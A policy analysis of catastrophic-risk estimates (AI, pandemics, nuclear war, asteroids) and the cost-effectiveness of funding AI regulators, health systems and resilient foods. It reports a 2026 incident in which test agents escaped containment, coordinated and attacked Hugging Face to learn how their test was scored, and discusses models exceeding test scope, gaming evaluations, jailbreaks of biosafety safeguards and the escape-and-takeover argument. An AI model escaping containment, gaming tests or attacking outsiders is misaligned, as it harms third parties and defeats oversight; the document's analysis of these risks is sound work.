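In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another over four stages. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity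 within five years.

The two groups still disagreed after months of argument. Individuals differed even more, with the middle 90% of answers on extinction through AI ranging from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who said zero. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* raises the possibility that the incentives were bad, a natural worry because nobody could collect a reward after extinction. It also compares the forecasts with Ord's total of about 16%, which exaggerates the gap because Ord counted permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. Forecasting closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

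The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer estimates, from a survey of its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Slow progress means that AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress means that by then it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. To use these estimates, a ministry needs its own view of how likely each scenario is. If it gave the rapid scenario a 25% chance and the slow one 75%, ignoring everything in between, the combined estimate would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

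Some estimates set the threshold for catastrophe so low that they are barely comparable with estimates of existential risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts in an MIT-led study judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. The study counted more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe, so a cyberattack could qualify on financial losses alone.

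The highest estimates come from people inside the AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

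These people know the systems well, but they are not a representative sample. Irving spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits it recruited through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. People who think a danger is grave are also more likely to work on it.

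| Who answered, and when | Event | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% | Shulman and Thornley |
| Ord, 2020 | existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic | 100 years | 3% | Shulman and Thornley |
| Ord, 2020 | full-scale nuclear war | 100 years | 5% | Shulman and Thornley |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | extinction from any cause | by 2100 | 6% | *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* |
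| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | extinction from any cause | by 2100 | 1% | *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment through AI | none stated | median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| Panel experts, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | Forecasting Research Institute |
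| Hubinger, September 2026 | extinction from AI | 10 years | over 10% | Los Angeles Times |

The figure of 10% appears in four rows and means something different in each.

### From a century to a decade

Budgets cover years, so a ministry has to convert risk estimates for a century into estimates for a shorter period, such as a decade. If the risk is the same in every decade, *x*, and the risk over the century is *P*, then the chance of getting through all ten decades is (1 − *x*)^10 = 1 − *P*, which gives *x* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/10).

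Ord's 10% risk from AI over the century is equivalent to about 1.05% per decade, since the tenth root of 0.90 is 0.9895. His 3% for engineered pandemics becomes 0.30% per decade, and his 5% for full-scale nuclear war becomes 0.51%. Treating the three as independent, Shulman and Thornley get a combined risk of about 17% for the century and 1.85% for the decade. From the decade figure, they estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of being killed in such a catastrophe within the decade.

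Their sum combines the probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI and from pandemics with the probability of a nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley assume that each of these events would meet their threshold of 5 billion deaths. As they acknowledge, this probably understates the pandemic risk, because a pandemic could kill billions without ending humanity's prospects. It could overstate deaths from AI, because Ord's 10% includes cases where people survive but permanently lose control.

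Constant risk is a fair assumption for asteroids but a poor one for AI, because the danger from AI comes mostly from systems that do not exist yet. Ord's 10% estimate for the century is compatible with very different levels of risk over the next ten years. If the whole 10% were spread evenly over the next twenty years, the risk would be 5.1% in each decade. If the dangerous systems were still more than a decade away, the risk over the next ten years would be close to zero.

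Several recent findings suggest that the risk comes earlier than Ord's figures imply. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. By the end of 2024, their estimate was 2042. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. If AI speeds up AI research, decades of progress could happen in a few years. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

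Progress might also stall. The second International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, allows for anything from a plateau to dramatic acceleration by 2030, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. Governments may also be better prepared in later decades, which would lower the risk just as systems become more powerful.

With rapid progress, the 2026 expert panel's median estimate rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. This implies a risk of about 2.0% per decade between 2030 and 2050 and 1.1% per decade afterwards. With slow progress, the rates are 0.46% and 0.20%. Ord's 1.05% lies between the two cases for the earlier period. Hubinger's estimate of 10% is far above both. If the risk were 10% in every decade, it would add up to 65% over a century.

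### The sceptics' case

Sceptics often object that predictions of AI catastrophe leave out steps. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that predictions of extinction are unscientific because they cannot be disproved. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI system could easily produce a deadly virus. Making one requires the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and a single mistake can ruin it.

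Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a clever enough system could trick a person into doing the lab work, since many scientists already ask AI models which experiments to run. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks it might not need a person and could use an automated lab. Both replies assume a system much more capable than its opponents, which is a large part of what sceptics dispute. Xing's objection is strong for systems like today's but weaker for the ones Larsen describes.

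The argument for extinction through a system that escapes control also has many parts. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets it out roughly as follows. People fail to specify what they want from an AI system. The system comes to value its own survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal. It improves itself until it is far more capable than people. It resists when they try to correct it, and they cannot stop it. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole chain would have a 3% chance. At 80% each, it would have a 33% chance. Reasonable people who disagree modestly about every step can therefore disagree tenfold about the result. The chain also leaves out misuse by people, which does not require the system to have goals of its own.

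The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader alternative, seeing AI as a normal technology. They argue that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy, that its progress has speed limits, and that people can control it without first solving alignment. If they are right, society will have time to notice problems and fix them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes all of these claims and their attempt to set aside a category of "speculative" risk. Another reply, *ai is not normal technology*, emphasizes biosecurity, which its author considers the most concrete catastrophic risk.

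Some forecasters on the 2026 panel had a similar hope, expecting smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. It is less clear whether governments would have time to respond, and optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress would leave them less time.

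Other critics object to the attention extinction receives. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse diverts people from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, regards centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, because AI will filter most of the information people see. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the causal claim behind the distraction argument. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does, and they note that more money could support work on both present and future harms. The distraction argument is about priorities, so even if it is correct, it does not change the probability of extinction.

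The sceptics' remaining case is substantial. Nobody has demonstrated every step by which a capable AI system would cause human extinction, and superforecasters who spent months on the question mostly gave low probabilities. These are good reasons to doubt an estimate like 50%, but they do not justify treating the risk as zero, since neither side has a record of superhuman AI systems to rely on.

### The 2026 incidents

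In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to Smartmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them so that they could beat it. TVW mentions other reports of frontier models breaking out of tests and hacking real companies.

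In these incidents, a leading developer failed to contain its own agents. Large numbers of agents worked together on something nobody had asked for, and they harmed an outsider in pursuit of a goal as ordinary as a test score. Such failures were once theoretical. Writers on AI risk had predicted this pattern, in which a system takes harmful steps because they are useful for its task.

The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents did not try to hurt anyone physically, and they attacked computers, which is very different from making and spreading a pathogen. The incident also did not test whether people could regain control of a system that kept resisting them. It happened during a test of hacking ability, where break-ins are more likely than in ordinary use.

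How far the incidents should change an estimate depends on how surprising they were. If someone thinks such an incident is three times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that isn't, their odds of catastrophe should triple. An estimate of 1% would rise to about 3%, and one of 10% would rise to 25%. A sceptic who always expected careless testing might think the incident almost equally likely in both worlds, and would hardly change their estimate. The factor of three is invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real one.

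The main surveys were done too early to measure the change. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel finished in June, a month before the attack. In October the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. That share is no higher than in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, but the samples and questions differ too much to rule out a shift.

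### One death under two headings

The risks overlap most clearly in AI-assisted bioterrorism. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* notes that Anthropic and Google have disclosed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons. Nuclear war can overlap with AI too. If an AI system in a country's nuclear command misread a radar signal as an attack and the country's leaders fired back, both AI and nuclear weapons would have caused the deaths.

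Forecasters disagree about how much of the total risk comes from AI. The median expert on the 2026 panel attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid-progress case, and roughly 30% in the slow case. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks even without AI.

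Adding overlapping risks together counts some catastrophes twice. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible futures, AI causes a catastrophe in 100 and an engineered pathogen does in 30. These figures both include 20 futures in which AI helped to make the pathogen. Adding 100 and 30 counts those 20 twice and gives 130, but only 110 futures contain a catastrophe. The analyst should list three groups: 80 with AI alone, 10 with a pathogen alone and 20 with both.

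Shulman and Thornley multiply survival probabilities, which gives a combined risk of 17% rather than 18%. This accounts for the chance that two separate catastrophes strike in the same century, but it doesn't correct for two experts each counting the same catastrophe under their own category of risk.

The safest way to avoid counting a risk twice is to check the definitions before adding estimates together. Ord's 10% is for AI systems that escape human control. A terrorist attack with a virus built using an AI model falls under his 3% for engineered pandemics, so the two figures overlap little. AI Impacts asked about any extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances, which could include such an attack. Adding Ord's 3% to the survey's 10% could therefore count the attack twice.

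The analyst can also double-count shared cases when crediting policies with preventing catastrophes. Suppose an AI rule would stop half of the 20 shared cases, and better control of laboratories would independently stop half. Together they would prevent 15, because the second policy would stop only half of the 10 that the first one missed. If each agency claimed 10, the ministry would fund the policies as if they prevented 20.

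## What extra money buys against each risk

A large risk justifies a large budget only if money can reduce the risk. If nobody knows how to lower a 10% risk from advanced AI, another billion dollars for inspectors achieves nothing, and the money would be better spent on a cheap programme that removes most of a much smaller risk.

Analysts compare programmes by their cost per percentage point of risk removed. If a programme costs *C* and removes a fraction *R* of a risk of *P* per cent, the cost per point is *C* / (*P* × *R*). A $1 billion programme that removes one hundredth of a 10% risk removes 0.1 points, so it costs $10 billion per point. A $100 million programme that halves Ord's one-in-a-million risk from asteroids and comets removes only 0.00005 points, so it costs $2 trillion per point. The asteroid programme is cheaper and removes a far larger share of its risk, but it costs more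 per point because the risk was so small to begin with.

A budget office can usually estimate *C*. Estimates of *P* for AI and pandemics differ by a factor of ten or more, and *R* is even harder to estimate because nobody can observe the same century both with and without the programme. Since few programmes could reduce the risk by a whole percentage point, most published estimates give the cost of reducing it by 0.01 percentage points, which is a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe.

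### Stronger health systems

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimated that a century of broad protection against pandemics would cost about $250 billion. The money would bring all human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keep them there. The World Bank had estimated that reaching those standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that this protection would cut the risk of human extinction by only 1%, because anyone who wanted to cause extinction would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical treatment.

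"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" estimated the extinction risk in three ways. One used a 2008 conference poll, which put the risk at 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one.

Another estimate started from a study of American research on dangerous pathogens, which put the yearly chance of an accident causing a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled that range to include deliberate misuse, multiplied it by four to include other countries, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction.

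They also extrapolated from past terrorism and war. In the records of biological and chemical terrorism, attacks become about a third as likely with each tenfold increase in deaths. If that pattern holds for attacks far deadlier than any so far, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that there would be one attack a year and that a tenth of the attacks on that scale would lead to extinction. A similar calculation for war gave a somewhat lower risk.

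| Basis of the estimate | Extinction risk over a century | Cost per life-year saved | Cost per 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference poll | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $125 billion to $5 trillion |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $31 trillion to $1,600 trillion |
| Pattern of past terrorism and war | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $18 trillion to $50 trillion |

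The last column applies the cost formula to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's inputs and is not in their paper. It makes the programme look extremely expensive, whereas the cost per life-year looks very low. The columns differ so much because the paper counts about 10^16 life-years lost in an extinction, enough for 10 billion people to live on Earth for more than a million years. When the paper discounts future lives at 5% a year, the poll gives a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, within the $100,000 that rich countries often accept for healthcare. The estimate from pathogen research gives $330,000 to $16 million. A ministry that gives little weight to distant generations would therefore need to trust the poll to justify the programme on extinction risk alone.

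A government could still fund the programme for its effect on ordinary pandemics, which the last column leaves out. If extinction is the main worry, more specific measures might be cheaper. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest contingency plans for the worst outbreaks, tests that detect unknown pathogens, and more staff to support the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2017 the convention's support unit had three people and cost less than $1 million a year, against about $77 million for the equivalent body for chemical weapons. Even a hundredfold increase would be small beside $250 billion, but nobody has measured *R* for such an increase.

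Some of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's inputs rest on evidence. The World Bank estimated the cost of the health systems, and the rates of small attacks come from sparse historical records. But the 1% cut in extinction risk is an assumption, and they call their 1-in-10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary". If the true cut were 0.1%, every cost in the table would be ten times higher.

### Food without sunlight, and AI safety research

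*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AI safety research with preparing for farming to collapse if a nuclear war or giant eruption blocks the sun. The world stores only about half a year's food, but people could still grow mushrooms and seaweed or make protein with bacteria that feed on natural gas. The proposal is to spend up to about $100 million on research and planning so that governments could expand such production quickly.

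The paper uses a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly draws each uncertain input from a range and records the spread of results. One version takes several inputs from a survey of global catastrophe researchers, and the other uses the judgement of one author, Anders Sandberg.

The survey version's averages allow a rough calculation. The chance of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia is about 0.6% a year, and the preparation stays useful for 20 years. Such a war would destroy 42% of the value of humanity's long-term future, and the preparation would prevent 30% of that loss. Multiplying these gives 0.6% × 20 × 0.42 × 0.30, or about 1.5% of the future's value, for an average cost of $80 million. If losing 1% of the future's value is as bad as one percentage point of existential risk, the cost is roughly $50 million per point, or $500,000 per 0.01 points.

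That price is very low, but it depends heavily on the 42% and 30% estimates, which are opinions. Sandberg put the loss from nuclear war at 7%, and Ord's figures imply about 2%.

For AI, Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that about 500 safety researchers would be working by the time dangerous systems arrived, and that doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. Each additional researcher would then avert 0.006% on average. They multiplied this by 1.4 because returns diminish as the field grows, and by 2.3 because one recruit attracts others. Each recruit would therefore avert about 0.02% of AI risk, at a cost of $6 million for a whole career. Their inputs imply an AI risk of around 5%, so reducing that risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost about $60 million. The 3% is the weakest input, and their range for it is 0.1% to 10%.

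In the survey version, the last dollar of a $100 million food programme had an 84% chance of being more cost-effective than AI safety research, and the first dollar had a 98% chance. With Sandberg's inputs, the chances were 93% and 99%. Reversing the result required setting three to five of the most important inputs to pessimistic values at once.

The survey was weak, however. Only 8 of the 32 researchers who received it replied. Two of the eight had co-written the study, and four were affiliates of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the organisation that ran the survey and researches these foods. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this probably biased the answers towards food. They also warn that uncertainty about the far future, which the model's ranges do not capture, greatly reduces their confidence.

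The first dollar does so well partly because so few people had worked on the problem. The alliance and its volunteers had put in less than $1 million, while the model assumed that AI safety research had already received $3 billion. In a companion study, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger and colleagues favoured spending the next dollar on preparing for a loss of industry but thought AI safety should receive more money in total. The average results from the two versions of that model differed by a factor of about 300, according to the paper's journal version.

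Neither study prices AI regulation, so $60 million per 0.01 points cannot stand in for the return on an inspector.

### Attempts to price 0.01 points

Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do good cost-effectively, have tried to set a price on cutting existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Their answers range from $100 million to more than $70 billion, according to *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which the charity evaluator SoGive commissioned.

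Some of this spread arises because some people estimated what a cut in risk is worth, while others estimated what it would cost. In a world of 7 billion people, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points saves an average of 700,000 lives. At $5,000 a life, roughly what the best global health charities need to save one, that cut is worth $3.5 billion. This is the most a donor should pay for it before preferring the health charities, but the cut may cost much less.

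*Thresholds* proposes three reference prices for reducing existential risk by 0.01 points. The lowest, $5.4 million, is the money donors hold for reducing existential risk divided by the total risk they want to remove. A project that costs less than this is excellent. The highest, about $3 billion, is based on a scenario in which up to 100 million people work for decades to reduce the risk of an otherwise certain catastrophe to zero. A project that costs more than this is probably very inefficient. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's health programme exceeds this highest price as a defence against extinction in all three of their estimates.

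The essay's middle price, for technical AI safety research, is between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. It assumes that 300 to 10,000 people have worked in the field for three to seven years each and have together cut existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. Payroll records could narrow the first two ranges. The cut in risk is a guess, and the essay acknowledges that the field may have increased risk, because warnings about powerful AI may have encouraged people to build it. SoGive added a note doubting several of the inputs.

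The same model's cost estimate depends heavily on the method of averaging. Its median cost is $27 million per 0.01 points, but its mean is $94 billion, because in a few simulated cases the research achieves almost nothing and the cost per point becomes enormous. A ministry that wants to reduce risk should instead divide the spending by the expected reduction in risk, which gives about $7 million per 0.01 points for the AI safety model. For example, suppose $100 million has an even chance of removing either 1 point or 0.001 points. The cost per point is $100 million in one case and $100 billion in the other, which averages about $50 billion. But the expected reduction is about half a point, so the cost per expected point is only about $200 million.

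| Spending | Cost per 0.01 points | Least certain input |
|---|---|---|
| Health systems, using the conference poll (Millett and Snyder-Beattie) | $125 billion to $5 trillion | the 1% cut in extinction risk |
| Resilient foods, survey version (Denkenberger and colleagues) | $50,000 to $50 million | long-term damage from nuclear war |
| Resilient foods, Sandberg's version (Denkenberger and colleagues) | $125,000 to $3.3 million | share of that damage prevented |
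| AI safety research (Denkenberger and colleagues) | $10 million to $5 billion | effect of doubling the research |
| AI safety research (*Thresholds*) | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | risk removed so far |

The two ranges for AI safety research overlap, but they don't independently confirm each other, because both start from a guess about how much risk the whole field removes.

### Asteroids, where progress can be counted

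According to Astronomy (2025), astronomers knew of about 200 asteroids more than a kilometre wide, or about 20% of the total, when Congress told NASA to search for them in 1998. NASA now lists 874 and estimates that about 50 remain, so the search is about 95% complete.

Searching for asteroids lowers the risk by showing which ones will miss and by giving years of warning if one will hit. At the long-run rate of impacts, asteroids this large pose a 0.02% risk per century. The remaining risk was about 0.016% when 20% of them had been found and known to be harmless, and is about 0.001% now that 95% have. The search has removed about 0.015 percentage points of risk per century.

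NASA's survey programme had a budget of $41 million in fiscal 2025. Spending that much every year since 1998 would have totalled about $1.1 billion, or roughly $740 million per 0.01 points. This probably overstates the cost, since some of the money goes to finding smaller asteroids. The result also concerns impacts that could cause a global catastrophe, very few of which would end humanity, so it can't go directly into the table above.

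The next dollar buys much less protection against these large asteroids. The NEO Surveyor telescope will cost $1.6 billion to build. Even if it found every remaining large asteroid and all were harmless, it would remove only about 0.001 points of risk, at about $15 billion per 0.01 points. The main reason to build the telescope is to find smaller asteroids, which could devastate a region.

Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. The share found rose from 24% in September 2014 to 45% in April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). In *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer* (2025), Mainzer blamed the missed deadline on telescopes too insensitive to spot faint, distant objects. The NEO Surveyor space telescope should find two thirds of potentially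 hazardous objects within five years, with a goal of 90% within twelve. Funding constraints have already raised its cost above $1 billion and delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028, so short-term budget cuts can make a programme more expensive.

Warning of an asteroid is useful only if somebody can act on it. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit around a larger one. The test showed that a collision can deflect an asteroid, but The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that there is still no working means of deflecting one that threatens Earth. DART's value therefore depends on detecting a threatening asteroid early and paying for another spacecraft in time.

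Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered, but AI regulators have no comparable estimate for flaws in models. A tester who finds ten flaws can't tell whether ten or ten thousand remain. Developers also keep changing their models, whereas asteroid orbits are predictable enough that an asteroid found to be safe usually stays safe for a century.

### From a regulator's budget to lower AI risk

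Money for a regulator reduces AI risk only through a series of steps. The regulator has to hire people who can test advanced models, and they have to find dangers that the developer missed. The developer then has to change its product or plans in a way that makes a catastrophe less likely. If any step fails completely, the money does not reduce the risk by this route.

There is good evidence that government testers can find real flaws. In July 2025, CAISI, the American testing centre, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new security flaws that could have let an attacker control the systems the agent could access and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a method of hijacking the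 agent, the full attack worked about half the time. The centre had only $10 million that year, which suggests that even a small agency can find something useful.

The UK AI Security Institute spent the summer of 2025 trying to defeat the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, including "universal jailbreaks", which get past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased safeguards, models without some of the usual restrictions, and the private reasoning of the systems that monitor users. With this access, the institute could find flaws faster than an outside attacker, but the access depended on OpenAI's permission.

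OpenAI fixed the two flaws CAISI had found within one business day, and it retrained some of its filters and corrected product settings in response to the British tests. NIST and the AI Security Institute confirm that they worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, but both refer readers to the companies' own posts for details. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in looking responsive.

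These fixes were also in OpenAI's commercial interest, since customers don't want a product that strangers can take over, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do if a finding meant cancelling a profitable model. No law required OpenAI to act on either institute's findings. The British institute has a route to its own government because its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, as Transformer notes. But in Washington, CAISI was peripheral both to the decision to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and to the blocking of Anthropic's models.

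There is very little evidence on whether changes in AI companies' behaviour lower the risk of catastrophe. The British institute judged that OpenAI's biological safeguards became substantially stronger during the tests. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have led OpenAI to ban a real attacker. This is useful evidence that one route to misuse became harder, but it leaves open how many attackers would switch to another model and whether such testing would prevent a system from escaping human control.

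Authority can matter more than money, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI carries a 1% risk of existential catastrophe over the next decade, and a fifth of that risk comes from flaws that tests could reveal. A regulator that costs $1 billion over the decade finds half of these flaws, developers act on half of what it finds, and half of their fixes work. The regulator then reduces the risk by 1% × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025 percentage points, at a cost of $400 million per 0.01 points.

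| Change | Risk removed | Extra budget | Cost per extra 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 points | none | – |
| Double the budget, so the regulator finds 60% of the flaws | 0.030 points | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Pass a law, so developers act on 90% of the findings | 0.045 points | close to zero | close to zero |

The law has four times the effect of the extra billion and barely changes the regulator's budget. A full comparison must also include the costs it would impose on developers. The example leaves out deterrence too. A developer that expects an inspection may fix problems before the inspectors arrive, so the regulator could be more valuable than its findings suggest.

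### How much money a regulator can use

The first limit on a regulator's growth is the supply of people who can do the work, since private companies pay them far more. FedScoop reports that Kratsios suggested specialists come to CAISI for limited "tours of duty". Some accept lower pay for the sake of the work. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's language models, heads AI safety at CAISI. But to grow quickly, a regulator may have to raise everyone's pay. Suppose 50 testers earn $200,000 each, and the agency can hire 50 more only by paying all 100 of them $400,000. Its payroll rises from $10 million to $40 million, so each new tester costs $600,000.

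Higher pay also does not create experts immediately. If a regulator hires a safety researcher from a developer, the public gains an independent tester, but the developer loses someone who was making its systems safer. The net benefit depends on how much the developer listened to that person. Over several years, better pay and steady funding could bring more people into the field, which is a reason to prefer predictable budget increases over sudden ones.

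NASA's planetary defence office shows that a public body can lack staff even when it has money for a large project. In May 2025, one full-time civil servant oversaw the office with help from one contractor, while NASA was building a $1.6 billion telescope. NASA's Office of Inspector General concluded that the office's management structure and resources were inadequate. An AI regulator could have the same problem if a legislature paid for computing and laboratories but not for people to manage them.

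Regulators that test AI models also need money to contain them. OpenAI reports that in a British cyber test that began in July 2026, models from OpenAI and another developer sometimes went beyond the test's scope. A regulator that runs more such tests without isolating the models better could cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent.

Development might also move abroad. Suppose developers in one country create 80 of every 100 units of the world's AI risk, and a new rule cuts the risk they create by a quarter, so world risk falls by 20 units. If a tenth of their work instead moves to a country where it is twice as dangerous as it was before the rule, world risk falls by only 10 units. These numbers are invented, and how much work would move is hard to predict. Developers can't easily relocate large data centres, and a government can apply its rules to any model sold in its market,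 wherever the developer is based. Testing requirements alone give companies little reason to leave, but strict limits on development give them more.

A regulator could do harm by giving false assurance. A minister who hears that a model has passed a government test may allow it into hospitals or power stations, although the test covered only computer security. The Hugging Face attack adds to this worry, because the agents were trying to learn how their test scored them. A system that can work out how a test is scored could pass it without being safe. Regulators can reduce the danger by publishing what each test covered and what it could have missed, but CAISI has been unable to publish its assessments since June 2026.

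Emergency food raises a similar problem, because leaders who know their people could survive a nuclear winter might take greater risks. Denkenberger and colleagues therefore reduced their estimate of the benefit of preparing for nuclear war by 4% on average in one version of their model and 0.4% in the other. An estimate of the benefit of AI testing should include a similar deduction, probably a larger one, because a test result directly affects the decision to release a model.

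### Paying for capacity before a crisis

Supporters of a larger regulator can accept most of these limits and still want to spend more now. If specialists are scarce and take years to train, a government can't hire a capable team in the week after a disaster. The British tests of OpenAI's safeguards lasted from May to August 2025 and involved roughly weekly meetings and specially built access. An agency without that experience would need time to learn how a developer's systems work before it could test them properly.

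Planetary defence is a good example of early preparation. In 2014 NASA had no official procedure for warning about a possible impact. It later adopted a rule requiring it to alert the rest of the government if an asteroid more than 10 metres wide has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth. When the asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that level in January 2025, NASA notified American officials and the United Nations. By the end of February, further observations had shown that the chance was negligible. The telescopes and the procedure already existed, so nobody had to set them up in a hurry.

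Millett and Snyder-Beattie make a similar argument about pandemics. They point out that governments have no clear plan for redirecting much of the world's economy to fighting an extreme outbreak, and recommend cheap experiments in advance with measures that could be expanded quickly.

The argument supports a modest permanent team more strongly than a very large one. The first testers give a government some ability to judge a dangerous model where it had none, while the five-hundredth mostly speeds up the work. Part of the budget would also go on keeping the team's knowledge current, because a test designed for today's AI models may be useless in three years, whereas an astronomer's methods will still work on the asteroids of 2040.

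A legislature that can't decide between $20 million and $100 million a year for CAISI could raise the budget in stages, checking each time whether the centre had filled its posts and whether developers had acted on its findings. If the posts stayed empty, it could change the pay rules before adding more money. If developers ignored the findings, it could give the centre legal powers. The stages would have to be short, because a regulator that takes a decade to reach full size will be too late if dangerous systems are only a few years away.

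## What AI regulation costs beyond the regulator's budget

A law that makes developers act on a regulator's findings adds almost nothing to the regulator's budget. The burden falls on developers and their customers through compliance work, delays and permanently lost benefits.

Officials, think tanks and trade groups have estimated the cost of compliance, mostly by assuming a number of hours or a cost per product. Economists have used models to study delay. Permanently lost benefits are the hardest to measure, because there is no record of products that were never built.

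### Compliance with the EU AI Act

The best-known estimate for Europe comes from Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), he put the cost of the Act, then still a proposal, at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. His press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, adds that a typical small or mid-sized firm would pay up to €400,000 to deploy a "high-risk" system, the Act's label for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring.

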